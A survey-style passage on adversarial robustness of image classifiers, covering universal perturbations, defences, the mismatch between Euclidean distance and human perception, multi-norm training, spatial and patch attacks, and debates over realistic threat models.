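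Ordinary adversarial training puts the maximum inside the sum, with a separate δ for each image. The largest average error under one shared δ cannot exceed the average of the largest errors under separate ones. Robustness to single-image attacks therefore carries over to universal attacks with the same norm and limit. The reverse is not true, because a network may be robust to every shared vector and still have a boundary very close to each image. The argument also does not cover larger perturbations or other norms.

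Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders, FARE and TeCoA, that other researchers had trained on single-image perturbations of up to 2 grey levels in the maximum norm. Under universal noise of up to 12 levels, FARE lost 13.4% of its clean accuracy and TeCoA lost 6.6%, so the training helped against perturbations well above its own limit. Under the Euclidean version, they lost 58.3% and 27.0%. That version has no fixed length, so the larger losses could come from the norm or from the size of the perturbation. The patch reduced FARE's accuracy by 96.2%, about as much as for encoders without adversarial training. These percentages don't include any clean accuracy that the encoders lost through the training itself.

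### Filtering and detection

In 2018, Akhtar, Liu and Mian proposed a defence that cleans the input before the classifier receives it. They trained a separate network to remove universal perturbations and a detector that examines how much this network changes an image. If the detector flags the image, the classifier uses the cleaned version. An attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the gradient calculation, so tests against old perturbations can overstate the protection. Filtering can also fail against attackers who ignore it. Lu and colleagues report that their attack on commercial models remained effective after several kinds of defensive preprocessing.

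Combining the predictions of several driving models did not help much either. Fernandez and colleagues found that patches still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time. Shared weaknesses among the models would explain this, and the group attributes most of the vulnerability to the vision encoders.

A service that received thousands of images with the same universal perturbation could recover it by averaging them and subtracting the average of clean images. Averaging reduces the differences between photographs but leaves the perturbation intact. If a pixel typically varies by 57 grey levels between photographs, the average of 10,000 images has an error of about 0.6 levels, while a universal perturbation at the 2016 Euclidean limit changes a typical entry by 5. This defence would not help against the first few images, or against an attacker who keeps switching between perturbations from a generator.

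## Where Euclidean distance disagrees with perception and meaning

A short calculation shows that the length of a perturbation can be a very poor proxy for its visibility, though researchers often use it as one.

### Equal lengths and unequal changes

A 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1 has 150,528 entries, so adding c to every entry produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 388c. Robustness tests on ImageNet often allow perturbations of length up to 3.

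| Change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Three pixels turn from black to white | 3.0 |
| Every entry becomes brighter by 0.02 | 7.8 |
| The image shifts by one pixel, and neighbouring entries typically differ by 0.05 | 19 |

The three white pixels stand out clearly on a black background, but they change only nine entries by 1 each, so the distance is √9 = 3, which is within the limit. The brightness change is only five grey levels and would be hard to see without the original alongside, but its length is more than twice the limit. The length of the sideways shift depends on the image's texture, because each entry takes its neighbour's value. For fine vertical stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, a shift of one pixel has a length of 78.

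Slightly shifting and rotating a small image can also move it far from the original in Euclidean distance. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two CIFAR-10 examples that are each at least 15.83 from their originals, out of a maximum possible distance of 55.43.

### What people notice

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether perturbations of the same Euclidean length affect people equally. They perturbed 100 CIFAR-10 images by a length of exactly 6, using two attacks. One attack started from an image with high structural similarity to the original, and the other started from an image with low similarity. Structural similarity is a score that compares local brightness, contrast and pattern. Ninety-nine people each saw one version of the images and chose among ten labels. They correctly labeled 93% of the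 originals, 89% of the high-similarity images and 57% of the low-similarity ones.

Two perturbations of equal length can therefore affect recognition very differently. However, the experiment does not show that people misread images within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, because a length of 6 is 12 times that limit and changes a typical entry by 28 grey levels. Structural similarity is not a safe replacement for Euclidean distance either. In one of the group's examples, pictures of two different animals scored as more similar (0.89) than a picture and a noisy copy of itself (0.77).

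Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. Participants saw three photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, each with ten patterns of change. They used the arrow keys to strengthen each perturbation until the image looked barely different from the original, then submitted it. The analysis kept the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

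On a photograph of a macaw, a pattern from projected gradient descent became noticeable at a median Euclidean length of 4.1, compared with 17.3 for a change that moved every pixel value by the same amount towards mid-grey. Euclidean length therefore understated the visibility of the adversarial pattern by a factor of about four relative to the even change.

In another comparison, the group changed the red values of 288 pixels in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or clustered around the eyes. People noticed the scattered changes at a median of 62 grey levels and the changes around the eyes at 37. Any p-norm gives both patterns the same size when each pixel changes by the same amount, so no p-norm can account for the difference.

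The 3-norm came closest to the human data among the measures the group tried. The group divided each distance by the distance from the original photograph to a black image, to put the measures on a common scale, and then compared standard deviations. The ranking is weak evidence because this division does not make the measures fully comparable. For example, squaring the Euclidean length would greatly reduce the standard deviation even after the division, but would not change which of two images counts as closer.

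*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) found an even sharper contrast with larger perturbations. In the experiment, 119 people saw 224 × 224 images for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine animal categories. The perturbations had Euclidean lengths of up to 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart. At the full length, perturbations computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, while those computed on an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of them. When these perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

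Human vision, like a neural network, is therefore much more sensitive in some directions than in others, and random noise is a poor guide to its limits. The length in this experiment was ten times the common limit of 3, and the evidence at smaller lengths is weaker. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) places a length of 5 below the threshold at which people detect noise, but it relies on pilot data. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed an adversarial pattern of length 4.1 on a larger image, but they expected a change and could look back at the original.

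Limits on the largest change to any entry have the same problem. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on vision-language models, all with a limit of 16 grey levels. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick half the images, these figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates.

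### Learned perceptual distances

A learned perceptual distance compares what a neural network computes from two images. The best-known one, LPIPS, feeds both images through an image classifier, rescales the outputs of several layers, and adds up the weighted squared differences. The weights were fitted to human judgements about which of two distorted images looked more like a reference.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) limits attacks by LPIPS distance instead of a norm. The attacker takes gradient steps, then moves the image back to within a set LPIPS distance of the original. This allows shape, colour and texture to change together, and training on such images is meant to make a model robust to kinds of attack the defender did not foresee. In a human study of seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS distance corresponded well to how easily people spotted the change.

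LPIPS also matches human perception of small shifts better than Euclidean distance does. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an attack of up to 8 grey levels had an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, about the same as the 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize. Saving the image as a high-quality JPEG gave 0.006.

However, a distance computed by a neural network has the network's weaknesses. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts with a reference image and two distorted copies, then perturbs the copy the metric ranks as closer until the ranking reverses. In one example the perturbation was hardly visible, with a root-mean-square change of 3.5. *LipSim* (2023) describes similar failures under Euclidean attacks in DreamSim, a newer learned distance.

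Several groups have tried to make learned distances robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS, and *LipSim* builds a distance with certified robustness. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarially trained image encoders can improve a metric's agreement with people and its resistance to attack. But these methods define an attack on the metric by a p-norm, the kind of measure the metric was meant to replace. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, therefore treat a lower learned distance only as lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people cannot see the change.

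Building a distance that agrees perfectly with the true labels is as hard as solving the classification problem. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another. With such a distance, anyone could classify perfectly from one example per class by choosing the label of the nearest example. The definition is very demanding, since it requires every cat picture to be closer to every other cat picture than to any dog picture. A distance that only has to judge small changes to one picture could be easier to build.

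### Small changes that alter the true label

Robustness tests assume that the correct label stays the same within the allowed distance. If it doesn't, a network that keeps its original answer is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues study these invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change alters the label people give but not the network's. The enlarged DeepFool perturbation that made a 1 look like a 7 had already shown that a change in the correct label is also a danger in training.

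In one of their ImageNet examples, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple. The one-pixel shift in the earlier table has the same length but leaves the bird intact. No single radius of robustness is therefore right for both changes. A network that ignored every change up to length 19 would classify the shifted image correctly but would also label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a network with a much smaller radius could misclassify the shifted image.

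The group tested the trade-off on handwritten digits. For each test image, their algorithm found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it within a limit. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the algorithm succeeded on 37% of images and hand editing on 88%.

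The next table shows how often three networks agreed with people on images whose human label had changed. The first row gives their agreement on clean images for comparison.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, Euclidean limit 2 | Adversarial training, maximum change 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels changed | 80% | 27% | 56% |
| Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 5% | 0% |
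| Changes of up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 19% | 16% |

Both robust networks did worse than the ordinary one in every test. Most of the attacks exceed the Euclidean network's limit, a length of 2. Changing 26 pixels, the average for the second row, can produce a length of up to 5.1. The network's failures therefore do not contradict its claimed robustness within the limit, but they show that training made it insensitive to meaningful changes well beyond it.

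Even a valid certificate does not prevent this problem, because it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, even when people would label the changed image differently. For another network, a proof guaranteed correct test labels on 87% of images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the algorithm produced at that limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

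The limit of 0.4 is extreme, since at 0.5 an attacker could turn every pixel mid-grey and erase the digit. Training at 0.4 still succeeds because the dataset contains neatly centred digits and few images between two classes, so a network can ignore large changes without losing test accuracy. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

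The same issue arises with photographs under a more common limit on the size of the changes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 grey levels. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 images on which the network failed. The team judged 727 of them invalid because too few of the four labellers had recognised the original object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

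Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5%. The group also estimated that people would score about 90% on the full attacked test set, assuming they correctly classified every image that the network did. The labellers were three members of the research team, a small and unrepresentative sample, and they also made mistakes on clean images. The limit of 8 grey levels allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, more than three times the usual limit of 0.5, so the share of invalid images could be much smaller in tests that use the Euclidean limit.

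### Perturbations that preserve the true label

For a linear classifier, we can calculate how much of the vulnerability comes from perturbations that don't change the true label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, compare a trained classifier with weights w to a true rule with weights w*. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's label but leaves the true score w* · x unchanged, which requires the perturbation to be perpendicular to w*.

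Let θ be the angle between w and w*, and R the ordinary distance from x to the classifier's boundary. Only the part of w perpendicular to w* can help the attacker, and its length is ‖w‖ sin θ. The shortest consistent perturbation therefore has length

R / sin θ.

In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and a score of −10, R was 2. If the true rule depends only on the first entry, the attacker may change only the second entry and needs a perturbation of size 10/4 = 2.5. If w and w* are parallel, no consistent attack exists.

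A consistent attack must preserve an input's true score, which is stricter than preserving its true label. An attacker who only has to preserve the label could also move the input deeper into its true class, which changes the true score. Errors under consistent attacks are therefore a lower bound on the errors that label-preserving attacks can cause.

In many dimensions, a small angle is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the entries of x are independent Gaussian numbers, scaled so that x typically has length 1. A consistent attack of length ε then exists with probability

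2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1.

When θ is 10 degrees, the classifier disagrees with the true rule on only 5.6% of inputs. Yet for d = 150,528, a consistent perturbation of length 0.01 exists for half of all inputs. The example shows how an accurate classifier can be vulnerable to perturbations that don't change the true label, although real images are far from independent Gaussian numbers.

More training data reduces the angle θ. In the group's calculations, errors under consistent attacks fell faster with more data than errors under all attacks. However, at any fixed ratio of examples to dimensions, even the best possible estimate of continuous weights leaves θ above zero, though θ can reach zero for some rules with sparse or discrete weights.

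Even exact knowledge of the data distribution can't always prevent errors from attacks that cross the true boundary. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label changes at 0.5. A classifier that follows this rule makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.05 can push everything between 0.45 and 0.55 across the boundary. The error under attack is 10%, and no other classifier does better.

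Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove general bounds on the gap between a classifier's error under Euclidean attacks of radius r and the lowest error any classifier could achieve without attacks. The gap is at most the classifier's ordinary excess error plus the share of inputs for which it predicts both labels within distance r, and at least half that sum.

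The two can pull against each other. If the best label differs in a narrow region, a classifier can ignore the region and make ordinary errors there, or it can respect the region and leave inputs on both sides of its edges open to attack. Let β measure how smoothly the probability of a label varies in its least smooth direction, and let α be larger when fewer inputs have almost equal chances of either label. When αβ is below 1, the worst-case gap for the best classifier is proportional, up to constants, to r raised to the power

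β(1 + α) / (β + 1).

With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the power is 0.75, so an attack radius ten times smaller reduces the gap by a factor of only about 5.6. When αβ is above 1, the gap is proportional to r. Greater smoothness in the other directions makes the classifier easier to learn but does not change this power.

Part of the remaining penalty comes from how researchers count errors. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker who moves an input from 0.48 to 0.52 changes its true label. The classifier answers correctly for the new input, but this answer counts as a mistake in the robust error, which is still calculated with the old label.

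### Dependence on scale and representation

All these distances also depend on the units of the inputs. In the three-class example from the section on DeepFool, the scores are 2, 1 + x and 4y, and the input is at the origin. If we record the second entry in units a quarter as large, it becomes u = 4y, and the third score becomes u.

| Rival class | Distance in x and y | Distance in x and u |
|---|---|---|
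| Second | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0.5 | 2 |

The classifier still gives every object the same label as before, but the nearest boundary now belongs to the second class, so the minimal perturbation changes only the first entry instead of only the second. In general, multiplying entry k by s_k divides its weight by s_k, so unequal factors change both the length and the direction of the minimal perturbation.

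Multiplying every coordinate by the same factor scales all distances equally and does not change which boundary is nearest. Rotations, including the discrete cosine transform in its standard orthonormal form, preserve lengths. The choice of units matters most for data such as medical or financial records, where one entry may be an age in years and another an income in dollars, and there is no natural way to convert between them.

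Photographs are less affected because all pixels share a scale. Programs for ImageNet commonly divide the red, green and blue values by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. These divisors are so similar that the direction of the minimal perturbation hardly changes, but it becomes about 4.4 times as long. Doubling the width and height of an image and its perturbation also doubles the perturbation's length, so a fixed limit of 3 is stricter at 448 × 448 pixels than at 224 × 224.

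## Attacks and goals that a smallest-distance test leaves out

Euclidean distance is one of several ways to limit an attacker, and many real attackers face no limit on distance. A network whose inputs lie far from the decision boundary in Euclidean distance may still fail when someone changes those inputs in another way.

### Converting between norms

Researchers write L2 for the Euclidean norm. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L∞ is the maximum norm of earlier sections, the largest change to any entry. L0 is the number of entries that change, and people usually call it a norm although doubling a perturbation leaves it the same. If a perturbation r changes s entries, then

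‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √s ‖r‖∞ and ‖r‖₂ ≤ ‖r‖₁ ≤ √s ‖r‖₂.

The lower limits are reached when only one entry changes, and the upper limits when all s entries change by the same amount. Also, ‖r‖₂² ≤ ‖r‖₁ ‖r‖∞, because each squared change is at most its own size times the largest change.

A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 entries. If every entry changes by 8/255, the usual L∞ limit, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74, which is more than three times the usual Euclidean limit of 0.5. An attacker who stays within the Euclidean limit can also exceed the L∞ limit by concentrating the change in a few entries. The table shows three perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5.

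| Entries changed equally | L1 | L∞, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| 300 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 3,072 | 27.7 | 2.3 |

Only the second perturbation is within both the L∞ limit of 8 grey levels and the common L1 limit of 12.

### Training against one norm or several

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 network against each norm separately and against several together. The table shows accuracy under attacks with the limits above. The last column is union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three attacks.

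| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| L2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 20.9% |
| L1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| MAX (all three) | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| E-AT (L1 and L∞) | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% |

Training against L∞ attacks gave almost no protection against L1 attacks. MAX attacks each image under all three norms and trains on whichever perturbation raises the error most, which takes about three times as long as training against one norm. E-AT uses either L1 or L∞ for each batch, so it takes little longer than ordinary adversarial training. Although E-AT never uses L2, its network's L2 accuracy is only 2.3 points below that of the network trained on L2.

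A linear classifier shows why. As in the section on DeepFool, the distance to a flat boundary is the score gap divided by ‖w‖₂ under L2, by ‖w‖∞ under L1 and by ‖w‖₁ under L∞. Since ‖w‖₂² ≤ ‖w‖₁ ‖w‖∞, the L2 distance is at least the geometric mean of the other two. For limits of 12 and 8/255 this is √(12 × 8/255), or 0.61, which is above the L2 limit of 0.5. (Croce and Hein print 0.6178, but their exact formula also gives 0.61.)

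If the boundary can have any shape, robustness under L1 and L∞ guarantees an L2 distance of only about 0.22. Croce and Hein tested which estimate describes real networks better by varying the L1 and L∞ limits while keeping their product constant. The guaranteed L2 distance ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but the networks' L2 robustness curves hardly changed, as the flat-boundary estimate predicts.

Protecting a network against several norms can weaken its protection against one of them. Three epochs of E-AT raised a large network's L1 accuracy from 8.1% to 58.3% but lowered its L∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. The results also depend on the limits set on perturbation size. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty based on statistics of the network's weights, reports record union accuracy at two sets of limits for L∞, L2 and L1: 2/255, 0.5 and 12, and 8/255, 1.5 and 12. The geometric means of the L∞ and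 L1 limits are 0.31 and 0.61, both below the corresponding L2 limit, so the argument for leaving L2 out of training does not apply to either set.

### Do L1 attacks need large changes?

An L1 limit restricts the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few entries. Shirian and colleagues tested whether L1 attacks depend on this concentration by also capping the change to each entry. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, caps of at most 32 grey levels preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success and reduced the largest change to any entry by a median of 80%.

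On a CIFAR-10 network, one L1 attack with a limit of 4 succeeded on 96% of images, and on 93% when each pixel value could change by at most 16 grey levels. The capped perturbations have a Euclidean length of at most √(4 × 16/255), or about 0.50. Nearly all the images on which the L1 attack succeeded were therefore also vulnerable at the usual Euclidean limit.

The attack has to keep the perturbation within the cap while it searches. Clipping finished perturbations to 16 grey levels instead lowered success from 92% to 47% for one attack and from 92% to 4% for another.

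On two networks adversarially trained against L∞, the main attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. This makes sense because these networks resist small changes to all entries, so an attacker has more to gain from large changes to a few. A second attack tolerated a cap of 4 grey levels on one of the two networks, but it had succeeded on only 6% of images without a cap.

### Rotations, shifts and warping

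Slight rotations and shifts can produce large perturbations, as the previous section showed. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, looked for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a shift of up to about 10% of the image's size in each direction. They compared a full search over 775 combinations with methods that need less computation.

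| Transformation | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Gradient search did no better than a single random guess on CIFAR-10. The network's error has many low peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on them. Exhaustive search is practical here only because the attacker chooses just three numbers.

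L∞ adversarial training raised accuracy under the full search only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Training on the worst of ten random transformations worked much better, giving accuracies of 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. A 30-degree rotation is easy to see, but tilted objects also appear in ordinary photographs.

Another approach is to design the network so that shifts barely affect it. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, where pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. The worst shift reduced an ordinary vision transformer's ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%. Their redesigned version removes fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and its accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%. Training it took 487 hours instead of 69.

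Spatial warping moves each pixel by a slightly different amount, keeping neighbouring movements similar so that the picture bends smoothly. The natural measure of its size is how far the pixels move. Euclidean training helps against warping. In Croce and Hein's tests, an elastic-warping attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0.2%, while a network trained against L2 perturbations kept 56.6%.

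### Patches and physical objects

A patch covers a small area of an image but can change the pixels there completely. Attackers can print a patch and stick it on an object, where it has to work from different distances and angles.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published patches for hiding traffic signs on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source network and car, 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The group's patches did about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic networks, so poor copies do not explain the gap. In the combinations that worked, success could reach 100%.

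The group suspects that memory is a major reason. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so a patch must hide the sign whenever the car could detect it. If a patch works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign throughout only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. A fake sign needs to be detected only once, so with the same odds it would almost always succeed. A success rate for single images can therefore greatly overstate how well a patch hides a sign from a car, and understate how well a fake sign works.

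### Text, programs and network traffic

Pixel values are quantities, so a small numerical change is a small change in brightness. Text and programs consist of symbols whose numerical codes are only labels. On common Intel processors, the instruction byte 116 makes a program jump if two values are equal, and 117 makes it jump if they are not. Changing this byte by 1 reverses the test, while adding thousands of bytes that the program never uses doesn't change what it does.

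Counting edits is not much better, because a single edit such as inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep it. An attacker also cannot take a small step along a gradient, because there are no points between two words. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to suggest which bytes to change and then tests many candidates. An attacker without gradients could test random candidates instead.

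The numerical entries in a network traffic record depend on one another. For instance, average packet size must equal total bytes divided by the number of packets, so an attacker cannot change the three independently. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives such constraints as one reason gradient attacks are impractical against intrusion detectors. It also cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector.

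### Why minimal perturbations are fragile

A minimal perturbation barely crosses the boundary, so a slight further change can restore the original label. In the GoogLeNet example from the first section, a typical entry changed by 0.24 grey levels. Saving the image as an ordinary file rounds every entry to a whole level, which erases changes of less than half a level. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 96% of the entries return to their original values and only about 40% of the movement towards a flat boundary remains, so the saved image gets its original label back.

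Random noise can have the same effect. DeepFool enlarges its perturbation by 2%, which leaves this image only about 0.007 beyond the boundary, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. If the boundary is flat, noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels per entry restores the original label about 43% of the time. The same noise would almost never change the label of the unperturbed image, which is more than nine of the noise's standard deviations from the boundary.

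Minimal perturbations may also transfer poorly, because another network's boundary is in a slightly different place. If the second network's boundary is flat and equally far away, but its normal is 45 degrees from the first network's, the perturbation has to be 41% longer to cross it.

A defender can exploit the small distance by attacking every incoming image and measuring how far it must move to change class. In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) used the Carlini–Wagner attack both to create adversarial images and to detect them. In their best result, the detection attack moved a randomly chosen adversarial image less than a randomly chosen original image 99.73% of the time.

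They also proved a bound for the Euclidean version. Suppose the first attack is converging to a boundary point and stops within a small distance ε of it. Under their assumptions, which include small enough steps, the second attack never goes more than 3ε from that point, so a more accurate minimum-norm attack is easier to detect.

Rottmann and colleagues do not claim that their detector is impossible to evade. On a flat boundary, doubling the minimal perturbation leaves the image as far from the boundary as it was at the start, so the detector can no longer recognize the attack by the second distance. The longer perturbation also withstands rounding and noise better, which gives an attacker who needs a reliable error another reason to go well past the boundary.

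### The dispute over realistic threat models

Many attackers also have no original input they need to stay close to. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) classify attackers by what they are free to submit and look for a real-world case of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with an undetectable change | None found |
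| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything with the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Standard robustness tests start from a random image and allow only a small perturbation, a setup closest to the first row. The group found no real system where that restriction made sense. Even where stealth helps, an attacker can usually accept a visible change or choose a different starting image.

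Attackers often have easier options too. Papers on adversarial examples frequently mention altered stop signs, but someone who wants a car to miss a sign can knock it over without knowing anything about machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs in any case.

An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Defences that reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs make it easier. For example, Shafahi and colleagues' training against universal perturbations raised AlexNet's error rate on unaltered photographs from 43.6% to 50.5%.

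Gilmer and colleagues then attacked an MNIST network that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit. They fooled it on every digit by changing only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing random lines across the image fooled it after a median of six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of this argument. He thinks the number of errors matters less than whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them on other networks. He also wants researchers to average accuracy with and without an attacker, weighted by how often attackers appear. If a defence loses a points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points under attack, it raises overall accuracy when attacks make up more than a/(a + b) of the inputs. AlexNet lost 6.9 points and gained 38.1, so the defence raised its overall accuracy if more than 15% of inputs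 carried a universal perturbation of the kind tested.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that Euclidean limits are not very realistic for images but defend them as a basic model. They point out that researchers have not solved even this case, and that Euclidean distances help to explain what networks learn and have uses outside security. Gilmer and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they criticise papers that claim to improve security and accept other reasons for studying small perturbations. But a basic model is much more valuable if its lessons apply elsewhere, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

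### Which Euclidean findings carry over

Researchers have adapted the search methods to other norms. FMN extended DDN's adjustable radius beyond L2, and Scionis and colleagues now build minimum-norm ensembles for L0, L1, L2 and L∞. The geometry of flat boundaries also correctly predicted that training on L1 and L∞ attacks would protect networks against L2 attacks.

Robustness to the attacks used in training carries over only partly to other kinds of attack. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks on eight kinds that had not been used in training any of them, including patches, artificial fog and warping.

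| Training | Patches | Fog | Average of all eight | Correct under all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.1% | 47.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 25.0% | 44.9% | 29.6% | 4.5% |
| E-AT (L1 and L∞) | 37.7% | 34.8% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

Training against L2 more than doubled the average, so Euclidean robustness protects against some very different changes. But L2 training did not help against fog, and E-AT made the network considerably more vulnerable to it. Rankings of networks also change with the norm, and gradient search fails on rotations, so even the search methods do not work for every kind of attack. Someone who needs protection against a particular attack therefore has to test that attack directly.
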